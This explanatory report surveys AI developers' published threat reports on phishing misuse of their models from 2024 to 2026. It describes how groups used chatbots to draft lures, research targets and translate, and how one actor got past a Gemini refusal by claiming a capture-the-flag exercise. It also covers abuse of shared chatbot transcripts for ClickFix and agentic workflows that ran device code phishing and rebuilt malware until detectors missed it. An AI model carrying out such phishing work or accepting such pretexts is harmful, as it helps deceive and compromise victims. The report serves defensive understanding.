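# What AI Developers' Threat Reports Show About Phishing

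## How AI developers find and report phishing misuse

Phishing uses deceptive messages or fake web pages to get people to give up credentials or money, or to run harmful software. Spear-phishing is phishing tailored to a particular person or organisation. The lure is the message or page that the sender wants the victim to believe, such as an email that appears to come from an aid agency. A threat actor is a person or group that carries out malicious activity, whether for a government or for profit.

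AI models can write phishing lures, and the companies that run the models can detect some of the people who request such lures. Since February 2024, four of these companies have published reports on threat actors they caught: OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), and Microsoft, which runs its own AI services and works closely with OpenAI.

The people in these reports mostly appear under labels, because investigators seldom know at the outset whom they are tracking. Investigators have a cluster of traces, such as servers, email addresses, pieces of malware, and a habit of targeting the same kind of victim. A label lets them add new traces to the cluster before they can identify anyone behind it. Each company keeps its own naming scheme, so one group can have several names. Microsoft says the North Korean group it calls Emerald Sleet overlaps with groups that other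 researchers call Kimsuky and Velvet Chollima. These groups may not be identical, since companies working from different evidence may draw the boundaries differently. Many labels begin with APT, for "advanced persistent threat", which Google uses for government-backed hacking. Anthropic numbers its own "generative threat groups", as in GTG-20006, and reserves the term for actors it has seen abusing AI.

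### The reports and their dates

OpenAI and Microsoft were the first to report, both on 14 February 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) announced that the company had closed the accounts of five groups: two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. Microsoft's companion piece, *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), described the same five groups at greater length.

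OpenAI's next report, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), came out in May and covered covert attempts to sway public opinion. *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) followed in October. OpenAI then published four collections of cases, all titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, in February 2025, June 2025, October 2025 and February 2026, followed by the *June 2026 Threat Report*. In the second half of 2026 it also published shorter reports on one or two operations each: a scam network in July, a Russian influence campaign in August, and, in October, two influence operations that used fake journalists and a fake think tank (*Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*).

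The Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks state-backed and criminal hackers, does this work at Google. It published *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) in January 2025 and an update that November. It released editions of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* in February, May, September and November 2026. Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025. Its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Microsoft returned to the subject in March 2026 and published *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) in April.

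Phishing appears throughout these publications, but no series is devoted to it. Anthropic sorts its September 2026 cases into seven areas of harm, including cyber operations, scams and fraud, and biological misuse. Phishing is not one of the seven, so readers have to look for it in cases about something larger, such as an espionage campaign that gained access through a phishing email. The scope also changes from report to report. Google limited its January 2025 study to government-backed users of the Gemini web application, which excluded ordinary criminals. By May 2026 it was also covering criminal groups and malware it had found outside its own services. Differences between the two reports therefore reflect both changes in the world and changes in what Google chose to examine.

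### From a lead to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists six steps in the company's procedure: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen, and share. The other developers describe their work less formally, but their accounts fit much the same order.

An investigation can start inside or outside the company. Anthropic lists its detection tools and enforcement team as internal sources of leads, and intelligence partners and openly available information as external ones. OpenAI's February 2024 cases began with Microsoft, which was then tracking more than 300 threat actors. Microsoft collected activity from infrastructure it already tied to known groups and passed its findings to OpenAI, which could look for misuse on its own platform. Google did similar work within one company, matching the technical signals it uses to track government-backed groups against activity on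 Gemini.

A tip from another company can help an AI developer find misuse. In July 2026, OpenAI exposed a scam network that it had investigated after a lead from WhatsApp. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), it banned the network's ChatGPT accounts, which worked in coordination to support investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams. The scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate their conversations with targets on WhatsApp and Telegram. OpenAI does not describe what the lead contained.

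The source of a lead affects who appears in the reports. Developers find known groups by matching those groups' signals against model use. They find a newcomer with no record only if one of their own detection tools flags the activity or someone affected by it complains.

The developer then reviews what the account holder did. This is hard because individual requests often look ordinary. Google observed in May 2026 that threat actors mostly use language models as everybody else does, for research and troubleshooting. A request to polish an English email reads the same whether it comes from an exporter or a spy. OpenAI said in its October 2025 report that it looks at patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions". The companies use their own models for some of this review. Google's analysts used a language model to help examine prompts in the January 2025 study, and OpenAI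 wrote in 2024 that its investigators use its models to pursue leads and assess an adversary's aims.

A review can also uncover activity beyond its starting point. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), OpenAI describes how a review that began with some AI-generated social media posts led to a sham research institute with its own website and a "sovereignty" index.

Attribution is the attempt to work out who is behind the account, and Anthropic says it does this only "where the evidence allows". The logs alone are rarely enough, so investigators look for links to outside evidence. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a phishing case in which OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts whose activity overlapped with groups that two security firms, Proofpoint and Volexity, had already described publicly. The email address behind at least one ChatGPT account had reportedly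 also sent phishing messages. This is a good link because it connects a record only OpenAI holds to one that outsiders made independently.

Most attributions are less certain than that, and their wording usually shows how confident the developer is. OpenAI judged that the July 2026 scam accounts "very likely" originated in Cambodia and that the network was "likely" operating in or around the city of Poipet, so it was more confident about the country than the city. Anthropic calls its attribution of GTG-20006 "consistent with" public reporting that ties the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. That phrase allows for other explanations, so a summary that says "Midnight Blizzard used Claude" overstates Anthropic's confidence.

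The developer then closes the accounts, though it is uncertain how much this hinders the threat actor. Google reported in May 2026 that some actors register accounts automatically, cycle through them, and use intermediary software to reach models anonymously, so a ban may remove little more than a login. Others use stolen access. Anthropic found that criminals it suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion collective had stolen the keys that companies' software uses to connect to AI services, and had used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Activity under a stolen key looks at first like the paying customer's own. OpenAI said that it had taken steps to make it harder for the Cambodian network to return, but gave no details.

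Finally, the company uses what it learned to improve its safeguards and shares its findings. OpenAI gave technical indicators from the July case to industry partners and the authorities. In 2024, Microsoft committed to notifying other AI providers when it detects a threat actor using their services. It also proposed adding shared terms for the ways attackers use language models to the public catalogues of attack techniques kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. One of these terms, "LLM-supported social engineering", covers most phishing work. Social engineering means manipulating people instead of machines.

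### Two kinds of evidence

Model logs record what a user asked for and what the model returned. They normally don't show whether anyone sent the text, who received it, or whether the recipient clicked. That information is usually in email systems, in breach investigators' records, and with victims.

The earliest reports describe phishing content without establishing that anyone sent it. OpenAI wrote in February 2024 that Charcoal Typhoon, a Chinese group, had created "content likely for use in phishing campaigns", and that Emerald Sleet had drafted content that "could be used" in them. Microsoft, which knew something of Emerald Sleet's operations, added that the group had relied on spear-phishing emails to gather intelligence from experts on North Korea. Together, the two accounts make it probable that some of the text was used in real messages, but they do not identify any such message.

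OpenAI and Anthropic mainly hold model logs. For other information, they depend on partners, published research and what users type into the chat. What users type is weak evidence. OpenAI based its estimate that the Cambodian network may have interacted with hundreds of targets on the scammers' own communications. Users also mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this and gives no figure for total losses.

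Google and Microsoft are better placed to observe phishing attacks than a company that only runs a chatbot, because both run large email services and investigate intrusions. Google's May 2026 report draws on Gemini activity and on cases from Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that organisations call in after a break-in. In January 2025, Google reported, based on logs, that some users had asked Gemini, without success, for advanced techniques for phishing Gmail users. It added that it had not seen threat actors get any better at bypassing its defences, a finding that required observing attacks on its own services. Microsoft's April 2026 article also uses observed attacks, rather than prompts, to break down threat activity by country, with the United States at nearly 25 percent, followed by the United Kingdom, Israel and Germany.

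Analysts who have both kinds of evidence cannot always connect them. Google's analysts saw propagandists use Gemini to draft articles and other material, but did not find any of it in circulation. Google's May 2026 report describes the reverse case, in which criminals wrote software to exploit a previously unknown security flaw. Google is confident that somebody developed the software with an AI model, but does not believe the model was Gemini. The analysts had no logs to consult, so they inferred this from the code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. A five-sentence phishing email offers far less material for such an inference, so an investigator who has only the email will often be unable to tell whether a model wrote it.

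The division has become less clear as threat actors hand over more of the work to models. When someone asks for a draft and pastes it into an email program, the developer sees only the draft. When the model operates the tools that send the messages and sort the stolen mail, much of the outcome also passes through the developer's service. Anthropic could report that GTG-20006 had taken mail from at least eight organisations, a result well beyond anything in the 2024 reports.

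### What the developers cannot see

These reports cover only the accounts that were detected. OpenAI conceded in its first report that it would "not be able to stop every instance" of misuse, and nobody inside or outside the company can say what fraction it catches. Careful operators are presumably under-represented, since they avoid mistakes such as reusing an email address that has already sent phishing messages.

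A developer also doesn't see what happens on other companies' models. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), OpenAI described actors, apparently from China, who seemed to have used or tried to use both its models and those of another American laboratory. A year later, it noted that threat actors may switch between models at different points in their work. One company's account of such an operation can therefore be accurate but omit the steps carried out on other companies' models.

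Models that people download and run on their own computers are a more complete blind spot, because no developer keeps logs of their use. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) called the developers' reports a "brief window" because he expected threat actors to be running their models locally by the following year. This prediction was too strong, at least on timing, since OpenAI and Anthropic were still catching spies and scammers on their hosted services in the summer of 2026. Companies that host models cannot measure how many others had already moved to local ones.

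The developers also choose what to publish. Anthropic says its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has identified. Microsoft chose the groups it profiled in 2024 because it thought they best represented the techniques that defenders should track. These are sensible ways to pick cases for a warning, but they don't produce a representative sample. If one report contains more phishing cases than the last, the cause might be more phishing, better detection, or a change in what the developer considers worth publishing.

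Google found in January 2025 that one Iranian group, APT42, accounted for over 30 percent of Gemini use by Iranian government-backed hackers. The figure covers only use that Google had already linked to Iranian groups it knew about, so it can't be used to estimate APT42's share of Iranian phishing or of phishing done with AI.

### Companies reporting on their own products

Each developer is describing misuse of a product it sells, which gives it a reason to emphasize refusals and bans. Anthropic, for example, reports that it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models and points to the safeguards on them. This may well be right, but Anthropic built those safeguards and only Anthropic has the logs.

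Some of the companies also sell security products, which gives them the opposite incentive, to make the threat look serious. Google's post *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announces its November 2026 findings and also presents Google AI Threat Defense, a product that uses Gemini. Microsoft's 2024 article recommends its Copilot for Security. This incentive doesn't make the cases false, but it gives readers more reason to doubt the adjectives and the broad statements about where the threat is heading than a finding that a particular group asked for a particular kind of email.

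Outsiders can check some of the findings. Proofpoint and Volexity had written about the groups in OpenAI's phishing case before OpenAI did. Anthropic notes that Microsoft had published a report in July 2026 on the method GTG-20006 used to steal data and deliver malware through hotel networks. Outsiders have no comparable way to check what a user typed, or what the model answered or refused, unless the developer publishes the exchange.

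## Researching targets and writing lures

A spear-phisher has to choose a recipient, invent a sender with a reason to write, draft the message (often in a foreign language) and handle any reply. Developers have caught people using models for each of these tasks, and most of the tasks appeared in the first reports.

In February 2024, Microsoft described how Crimson Sandstorm, a group it connects to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, had used a language model to write several phishing emails. In one, the group pretended to be an international development agency. Another was meant to draw prominent feminists to a website about feminism that the attackers had built. Emerald Sleet, the North Korean group, used a model both to draft content and to identify think tanks, government organisations and experts that dealt with defence or with North Korea's nuclear weapons programme. Microsoft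 had already observed the group posing as universities and non-governmental organisations and inviting experts to comment on policy towards North Korea. Such emails need no link or attachment, because the sender wants the information in the expert's reply.

Microsoft found nothing particularly novel in these requests and had not identified any significant attack that used the models it was monitoring. Later reports describe the same kinds of requests in more detail, and a few link them to emails that people received.

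### Choosing a target

Users researching targets typically gave the model a company, a person or a field of interest, and the model returned a summary of public information. Google reported in February 2026 that UNC2970, a North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters, had used Gemini to look up major cybersecurity and defence companies and to map particular technical jobs and their salaries. A genuine recruiter would ask for the same things, but Google judges the research by the group's record, and believes the group was gathering material for convincing recruiter personas and looking for people who would be easy to compromise. Google does not describe any resulting email, so the case shows only research that could support phishing.

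Two other cases from the same report come closer to showing what the research led to. An unattributed actor that Google calls UNC6418 used Gemini to look for account credentials and email addresses. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the actor target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. This is about the most direct link between research and phishing in these reports. The evidence on Temp.HEX, a group based in China, is weaker. The group used Gemini and other AI tools to compile details on individuals, including some in Pakistan, and on separatist organisations in several countries. Google did not see the group attack the people it had researched, but the group's campaign included similar targets in Pakistan soon after.

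In November 2025, Google described an attempt by APT42, the Iranian group, to go beyond public information by building a "Data Processing Agent" that would turn plain-language questions into database queries. APT42 gave Gemini the layout of several kinds of sensitive personal data. The group wanted to find the owner of a phone number, follow a person's travel, or list people who shared an attribute. Such a tool could help pick phishing victims, but it would serve surveillance equally well. Google reports only that the group was developing and testing it.

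In Anthropic's September 2026 report, GTG-20006, a suspected Russian espionage actor, used AI to collect public information and build target lists for phishing, and phishing followed. The report also describes GTG-30004, an Iran-linked actor that used an automated tool to profile hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. Such profiles could help someone write convincing lures, but profiling alone is not phishing. Even in the more automated cyber operations that Anthropic describes, people chose the targets.

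### Inventing a sender and a reason to write

According to Google, APT42 gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get the target to engage. The group also used Gemini to find official email addresses and to research potential business partners for a credible pretext to write. In the earlier report, Google noted that the group often impersonated people from prominent think tanks, with lures about security technology, event invitations or geopolitics. The operators still had to find the biography and judge whether the suggested persona would convince somebody who knew the field. Google describes the output as material for phishing campaigns, but does not say whether any particular persona deceived a target.

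OpenAI's February 2026 report describes an approach to chosen individuals more fully, in a case it named "Silver Lining Playbook". A small set of accounts, probably in China, drafted English emails to state-level US officials and to policy analysts in business and finance. The emails purported to come from employees of Nimbus Hub Consulting, a Hong Kong company with a website and LinkedIn profiles, and appeared to invite the recipients to paid consultations. The users wrote their instructions in Simplified Chinese, which is standard in mainland China, whereas Hong Kong typically uses Traditional characters.

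These users told ChatGPT that each email had to establish the firm's expertise, cite the recipient's public-sector background as the reason for choosing them, offer good pay while staying vague about the work, and suggest a video call on another platform. One user uploaded screenshots of the LinkedIn profile of an American based in Shanghai and told ChatGPT to use them to personalise the draft. ChatGPT wrote the drafts. It also used public sources to answer separate questions, such as which states have large concentrations of federal officials and what certain Voice of America hosts were interested in. A user who claimed to be a novice programmer asked for help installing face-swapping software, specifically its live mode, which may mean that somebody was preparing to join the video calls with another person's face.

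OpenAI could not determine whether anyone sent the emails or replied to them. It thinks they may have been part of a foreign intelligence service's attempt to recruit people, a tactic that several governments have warned about. On that evidence, the case is social engineering but not clearly phishing, because OpenAI describes no draft that asked for a password or payment or delivered malware.

### Drafting and translating

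Because most requests look ordinary, users seldom need to tell a model that an email is for phishing, and those who do risk a refusal. In October 2025, OpenAI said that its models had consistently refused outright malicious requests. Other users invent a harmless purpose. Google observed a China-linked actor who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a compromised system and got a safety response. The actor then claimed to be in a "capture-the-flag" exercise, a kind of hacking competition, and received useful information. It later used the same excuse when asking for help with phishing.

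Some drafts are recognizable as phishing from their content. OpenAI banned a cluster of Korean-language accounts that had drafted emails in Korean, often about cryptocurrency, designed to look like messages from government bodies or financial companies. The accounts also worked on copies of the pages that websites use to screen out bots. Their activity overlapped with a spear-phishing campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that the security firm Trellix had documented. However, OpenAI could not independently attribute the accounts and does not connect the drafts to particular victims. The users prompted mainly in Korean, so they apparently wanted help with writing rather than translation.

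Many other attackers use AI mainly for help with language. APT42 used Gemini to translate into and out of local languages, including articles and messages with specialised vocabulary, and to explain phrases and references that a non-native reader would miss. Phishers need translation in both directions because they have to understand the reply as well as write the first message. The human contributes less here than at the earlier steps, since an operator who reads the target's language badly can ask for a more formal tone but can't easily tell whether the result sounds right. Google warns that this use of AI is making poor grammar and missing cultural context, which recipients have long treated as signs of phishing, less reliable.

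### Keeping up the conversation

A phisher can start with a harmless email, continue the exchange, and send the harmful link or file once the target trusts him. In its February 2026 report, Google calls this "rapport-building phishing" when a model helps maintain a believable conversation over many turns.

The tactic does not depend on AI. Proofpoint's *Phish and Chips*, a report on attacks against Taiwan's semiconductor industry, describes a Chinese group that sent harmless emails to start conversations with legal staff at a chip company in October 2024. Proofpoint thinks the group was probably preparing to install a backdoor, which is hidden software that gives an attacker remote control. The report does not mention AI in connection with these emails.

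Google describes models conducting such conversations but offers limited evidence that they do. The two groups it discusses under this heading, APT42 and UNC2970, used Gemini for research, personas and translation, all of which help someone prepare for a conversation. Google's November 2025 report includes a case closer to an actual exchange. UNC1069, a North Korean group that steals cryptocurrency, had Gemini write work-related excuses and requests to reschedule meetings in Spanish. Such messages make sense only if the target has already agreed to meet. UNC1069 also tried to get Gemini to write fake software-update instructions that would extract users' credentials, so there is little doubt about its purpose.

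Scams provide better evidence of models conversing with targets. In February 2026, OpenAI described a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, whose social media advertisements led Indonesian men to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot asked what kind of woman and relationship they wanted, then sent them to Telegram. There, the network combined automated replies with human workers who used ChatGPT. People remained closely involved in getting the money. To push the target into ever larger payments, a "mentor" eventually took over and sent emotionally manipulative messages that ChatGPT had written or translated.

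### UTA0388: the drafts and the emails

For one phishing operation, readers can compare what users asked a model to write with the emails people received. The users' accounts belonged to a Chinese-language cluster that OpenAI described in October 2025. OpenAI linked the cluster, partly through an email address, to the groups that Volexity calls UTA0388 and Proofpoint calls UNK_DROPPITCH.

The users routinely had ChatGPT write a short, formally polite email from an academic, industry or conference persona, in English, Japanese, Simplified Chinese or Traditional Chinese. They then often asked for small changes, such as a different tone, regional wording or a reference to a specific institution. Despite these efforts to improve the emails, they left implausible contact details in the signature blocks. These may have been placeholders that the model wrote and nobody replaced.

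The same users explored a more automatic method, which they hoped to build with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model. The method would analyse web content, generate a list of email addresses, and write something likely to interest each person on the list. OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead or, if so, which model they used.

In April and May 2025, Proofpoint saw UNK_DROPPITCH email analysts at large investment banks who specialised in Taiwan's semiconductor and technology sectors. The group posed as a fictitious investment firm that wanted to collaborate with them. One email linked to an archive containing a backdoor that Proofpoint calls HealthKick. In June, the group targeted American universities and think tanks.

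*Tall Tales* (Brown, Scott and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, reports that emails to the World Uyghur Congress and a Tibetan organisation, TibCERT, also delivered HealthKick. The emails came from an address that Volexity had reported and that closely resembled one on Proofpoint's list. These findings match the three kinds of target that OpenAI named: Taiwan's chip sector, American academia and think tanks, and ethnic and political groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI also found that some of the code the users were developing resembled HealthKick and its successor, GOVERSHELL. These overlaps are good reason to think that the accounts belonged to people running real phishing campaigns, although OpenAI does not match any draft to an email that somebody received.

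Proofpoint does not discuss AI or odd text in the UNK_DROPPITCH emails. Volexity, which studied UTA0388's campaigns from June 2025 onwards, found a lot of odd text. Some emails combined English, Mandarin and German, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns*. The archives that carried the malware also contained pornographic videos, nonsensical text and Buddhist chants. UTA0388 sent up to 26 phishing emails within three days. In *APT Meets GPT*, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Volexity judged with "medium confidence" that the group had used automation, "LLM or otherwise", to generate and send content with little or no human oversight in some cases.

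This is hard to reconcile with the careful editing that OpenAI saw. Perhaps the group built the automated system it had been researching, and that system produced the strangest emails. OpenAI does not mention German, which fits this explanation, but it may not have listed every language. Different operators may also have worked to different standards, or a script may have garbled reasonable drafts while assembling the emails. The published evidence does not show which explanation is right. People were probably still involved after a break-in, because Proofpoint noticed typing errors in the commands the group sent to infected computers.

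Mismatched text can also result from human error alone. Brown and colleagues describe a separate group that wrote to the journalist Scilla Alecci in June 2025, posing as a Chinese court employee falsely accused of embezzlement. The sender's displayed name did not match the signature, and it changed during the exchange while the address stayed the same. The wrong names seemed to belong to other personas or to real people the attackers were impersonating, so the researchers attribute the errors to poorly managed personas. In emails from another group, called GLITTER CARP, the names looked random. The researchers cite Volexity's view that such mistakes suggest automation, but they are inconsistent about which group Volexity saw. In this passage they identify it as GLITTER CARP, while elsewhere they treat the senders of HealthKick as a separate group. The shared sender address is therefore better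 evidence than their matching of group names.

### Scams that use similar writing

Criminals ask models for many of the same things as spies. The Cambodia-based network that OpenAI exposed in July 2026 used ChatGPT to create dating personas, fictitious investment experts and fake police officers. Its members also generated images of forged passports, legal notices and stock-purchase confirmations. To chat with targets, they gave ChatGPT the story and often the victim's latest message, and it returned a reply or a translation. Workers then kept the conversations going and told victims to pay. Some of these workers may have been victims themselves. Users kept records of employees' debts and fines, and some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts.

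Only part of this is phishing in the usual sense. When a scammer poses as the police and demands payment of an invented fine, the recipient has to mistake the sender for a real authority, as with a fake bank email. A scammer who uses a dating persona to win someone's affection over several weeks, then recommends a cryptocurrency investment, also obtains money by deception. But that victim is relying on a relationship the scammer has built, and may never receive a message that imitates a known organisation. The network switched between these methods and sometimes combined them, so not all of its activity counts as phishing.

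Another operation in OpenAI's February 2026 report, which OpenAI called "False Witness", is closer to phishing. Scammers posed as lawyers and as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. They offered to recover money that people had lost to earlier scams, and asked for fees and deposits in advance. They most often asked ChatGPT to translate messages to and from targets, sometimes requesting American English or the style of a lawyer. They also used it to make a fake bar association membership card. OpenAI could not verify the losses that the scammers mentioned, but the FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms had issued public warnings about the scam, which is outside evidence that it reached the public.

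## Building phishing sites and running campaigns

Besides a well-written email, phishers need a web domain with a plausible name, a page or file for the victim to open, a way to send the messages, and a way to use the passwords, payments or mailbox access they capture. AI developers have found models helping with each of these jobs. In some cases investigators had only the finished site or program and had to infer that a model had helped to build it. In one case, Anthropic could see Claude doing much of the work.

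### COINBAIT

In November 2025, Google found a phishing kit, which is ready-made code for fake login pages and for collecting what victims enter. The kit, which Google named COINBAIT, imitated a major cryptocurrency exchange to collect customers' credentials. In February 2026, Google judged that AI coding tools had "likely accelerated" the kit's construction.

The evidence came from the kit's code. It used a database component named after Lovable, a commercial service that builds web applications from plain-language descriptions, and loaded images from Lovable's servers. The kit was also a complete web application with elaborate handling of pages and sessions, which Google considers typical of code that a tool generates from a short, general request. The code also contained many logging messages, like those programmers write for testing, that recorded each step as the kit tracked a victim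 and stored password attempts.

The references to Lovable are the strongest of this evidence, because they are hard to explain unless the builder used the service. The other signs are weaker, since human programmers also write elaborate applications and forget to remove test messages. The Lovable references don't show how much of the kit the service wrote, or whether the builder could have made it without the service, so Google's cautious wording seems right.

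Google was more confident about who had used the kit. It has "high confidence" that some of the COINBAIT activity overlaps with UNC5356, a profit-seeking group that uses text messages and phone calls to phish customers of financial and cryptocurrency companies. Google based this judgement on shared servers and domains, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone used AI. Google also saw some evidence that COINBAIT is a service supplied to several criminals, which would explain why only part of the activity matches UNC5356.

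People still made some decisions while the kit was running. A few log messages record an administrator approving or redirecting a victim's session, so an operator could apparently control what the victim saw next.

The group used Lovable for hosting as well as coding. Network filters that would block an unfamiliar domain are more likely to let through content from a well-known service. The group also hid its servers' addresses by routing its phishing domains through Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic between websites and their visitors. In May 2026, Google reported that both state-backed and criminal groups were using AI app-building platforms, but it did not describe another phishing kit made with one.

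### Chatbot transcripts as lures

An attacker can also use an AI company's own website as the deceptive page. Starting in early December 2025, Google saw criminals do this with a technique called ClickFix, in which a page offers a fix for a computer problem, but the fix is a command that installs malware. The criminals got chatbots to write ordinary-looking advice on a common task, such as clearing disk space, that gave the harmful command as the solution. They then published the conversations through the chatbots' sharing features and directed people to them, sometimes with paid ads.

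Victims therefore landed on a genuine page belonging to a company they had heard of. The criminals did this with ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok, and their malware collected browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and files from Mac users. Google had not previously seen anyone abuse the sharing feature like this, though ClickFix was well established. The models contributed little technically, since the attackers wrote the command themselves, but they gave the attackers fluent instructions and a trusted web address.

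Sellers on criminal forums advertised one toolkit, Xanthorox, as a custom, self-hosted AI that could produce malware and phishing content autonomously, but Google found that it ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini. Google also noted growing interest among criminals and state-backed groups in automating spear-phishing with agents, which are models set up to carry out a series of steps with software tools and little human direction. In February 2026, it had not yet seen evidence of such capabilities in real attacks.

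### GTG-20006

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a working campaign roughly like those the sellers had advertised. It was run by GTG-20006, the suspected Russian espionage actor with possible ties to Midnight Blizzard. One of the group's operators, a Russian speaker, uses the handle "JackPoterz". The targets included Ukrainian and other European government bodies, diplomatic and defence organisations, and people connected to American foreign policy.

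According to Anthropic, the actor built workflows, or chains of steps for an AI model to carry out, that covered most of the practical work of phishing. Some workflows researched and registered domain names and configured the servers that would send the emails. Others sent the emails and monitored the channels that infected computers use to report back, to see whether anyone had been compromised. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the workflows' "skills", which are reusable instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

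The work was divided differently in the UTA0388 case, where users asked for an email and then for changes to its tone. A person who improves a skill changes how the agent will handle every later email or server, and doesn't need to be present for each one. People still had to design the workflows and notice when they went wrong. Anthropic adds that, across the operations in its report, people also reviewed what the agents took.

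The actor's phishing platform imitated government organisations and other priority targets, and a separate console managed the compromised accounts. AI also helped maintain the malware that some lures delivered. Agents checked whether security products could detect each program. If one could, the agents modified and rebuilt the program until it was no longer detected, then staged it on disposable servers for victims to download. Anthropic argues that attackers who do this can get around detections faster than defenders can write them, "at least in theory". It does not report how often the agents succeeded or how long a rebuild took.

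GTG-20006 gained access mainly through device code phishing. Services such as Microsoft 365 let people sign in on a device without a convenient keyboard by typing a short code from that device into a genuine sign-in page on their phone or computer. In device code phishing, the attacker starts such a sign-in and persuades the victim to enter the resulting code, which unknowingly gives the attacker access to the victim's account.

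The usual advice to check the web address is little help here because the sign-in page is real. The attacker gets a token rather than the password. A token is a piece of data that shows the service that the user has already signed in. GTG-20006 managed this work with a framework it called "Embassy Kit", part of a larger platform for stealing cloud email. The actor also used AI to automatically register its own devices with victims' organisations, which helped it keep its access.

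The figures in this case measure different things:

- **Targets.** Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the actor had targeted. The total covers planning and reconnaissance as well as live operations, so it is not a count of victims.
- **Stolen mail.** The token-theft campaign took mail from at least eight organisations, among them a national prosecutor's office, a military education institute and a regional intergovernmental body. Embassy Kit was only part of the platform behind this, and Anthropic does not say that device code phishing opened every one of the eight.
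- **Scanned systems.** The actor scanned email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. Anthropic does not explain how this number relates to the "more than 20" targets.

Anthropic doesn't report how many emails the workflows sent or how many people entered a code, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

Anthropic does not say that phishing made any of the other thefts in the case possible, so they should not be added to the phishing total. The actor took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African technology authority after stealing credentials to a VPN appliance, a device that lets staff connect remotely. It also copied the mailboxes of at least two drone-component makers and took over WhatsApp accounts, including those of former senior Ukrainian officials.

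### Microsoft's account of CaptiveCrunch

Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026), published on 31 July, describes closely related activity as seen on the networks and computers under attack. The campaign is named after captive portals, the pages that hotels and other venues show guests before letting them onto the Wi-Fi. From early May 2026, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2945 manipulated traffic on such networks to route guests' connections through its own servers. Some guests then saw ClickFix pages or fake update notices that delivered malware.

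From 16 July, Microsoft also saw some of these pages send guests to a device code sign-in. Microsoft did not consider the technique fundamentally new, and says that Midnight Blizzard had used device code phishing since August 2024. The setting made it more dangerous. The attacker doesn't need to send an email, and people joining a hotel network expect to sign in to something, so they may be less suspicious of a request for a code.

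The two companies' accounts are consistent. In July, Microsoft was still investigating how the group had got into the Wi-Fi networks, and suspected it had done so through shared services because many of the networks had similar equipment. Anthropic reported in September that GTG-20006 had compromised at least three vendors that run hotel Wi-Fi, then used stolen administrator credentials to redirect guests' traffic.

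Some smaller details also match. Anthropic lists CloudSyncSvc among the actor's malware, and Microsoft found a malicious program disguised as "Cloud Sync Service", which operators controlled through a panel branded "CloudSync Console". Both companies also describe malware that stops a computer's security software from receiving updates. They are probably describing the same operators, although Anthropic explicitly equates only the methods, not the groups GTG-20006 and Storm-2945. The accounts aren't fully independent, however, since Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with its investigation.

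Microsoft is firmer about attribution. It assesses that Storm-2945 is a sub-cluster of Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Its reasons include technical similarities to an earlier Midnight Blizzard sub-cluster, the group's methods of stealing email, and its choice of victims.

Microsoft is less specific than Anthropic about how AI was used. It says that Storm-2945 used AI to support "a significant portion" of the operations, and dates the group's AI-augmented work, including targeted device code phishing, to February 2026. It does not say which tasks, such as registering domains or sending messages, involved AI. Microsoft says only that AI "might have" been used to write one program, which stole saved passwords and sign-in tokens. Its evidence is that the code had a consistent style and full comments on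 the purpose of each decision, including which Microsoft detections it was meant to avoid. Google makes a stronger claim, "likely", about COINBAIT, where the code pointed to a particular AI service.

The control panel suggests that Storm-2945 still expected people to do a lot of manual work. It had separate accounts for several operators, who could browse a victim's files, request screenshots or type commands. A step-by-step menu let them build new malware by selecting options. Microsoft does not attribute these functions to a model, and conventional software can automate them.

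### Google's 2026 findings on automation

Google's 2026 reports describe agents doing more and more of the work in cyberattacks, but much of that work is not phishing. In May, Google described a suspected Chinese actor that used agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents mapped the targets' systems and looked for weaknesses, which doesn't require deceiving anyone. The report's phishing findings concern target research and better-tailored lures. For example, users had models lay out the structure of finance, security and human resources departments, which helps attackers write to people with valuable access. Google did not describe agents sending the messages or handling the results.

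The September report included a credential-theft operation that was not phishing. According to Riley (2026), in *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, a suspected profit-seeking actor broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and used an AI coding chatbot to build a multi-agent system there. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* adds that the attacker planned, built and carried out the campaign in under six hours, and that it compromised thousands of third-party credentials. The agents fixed their own errors and changed their internet addresses without an operator.

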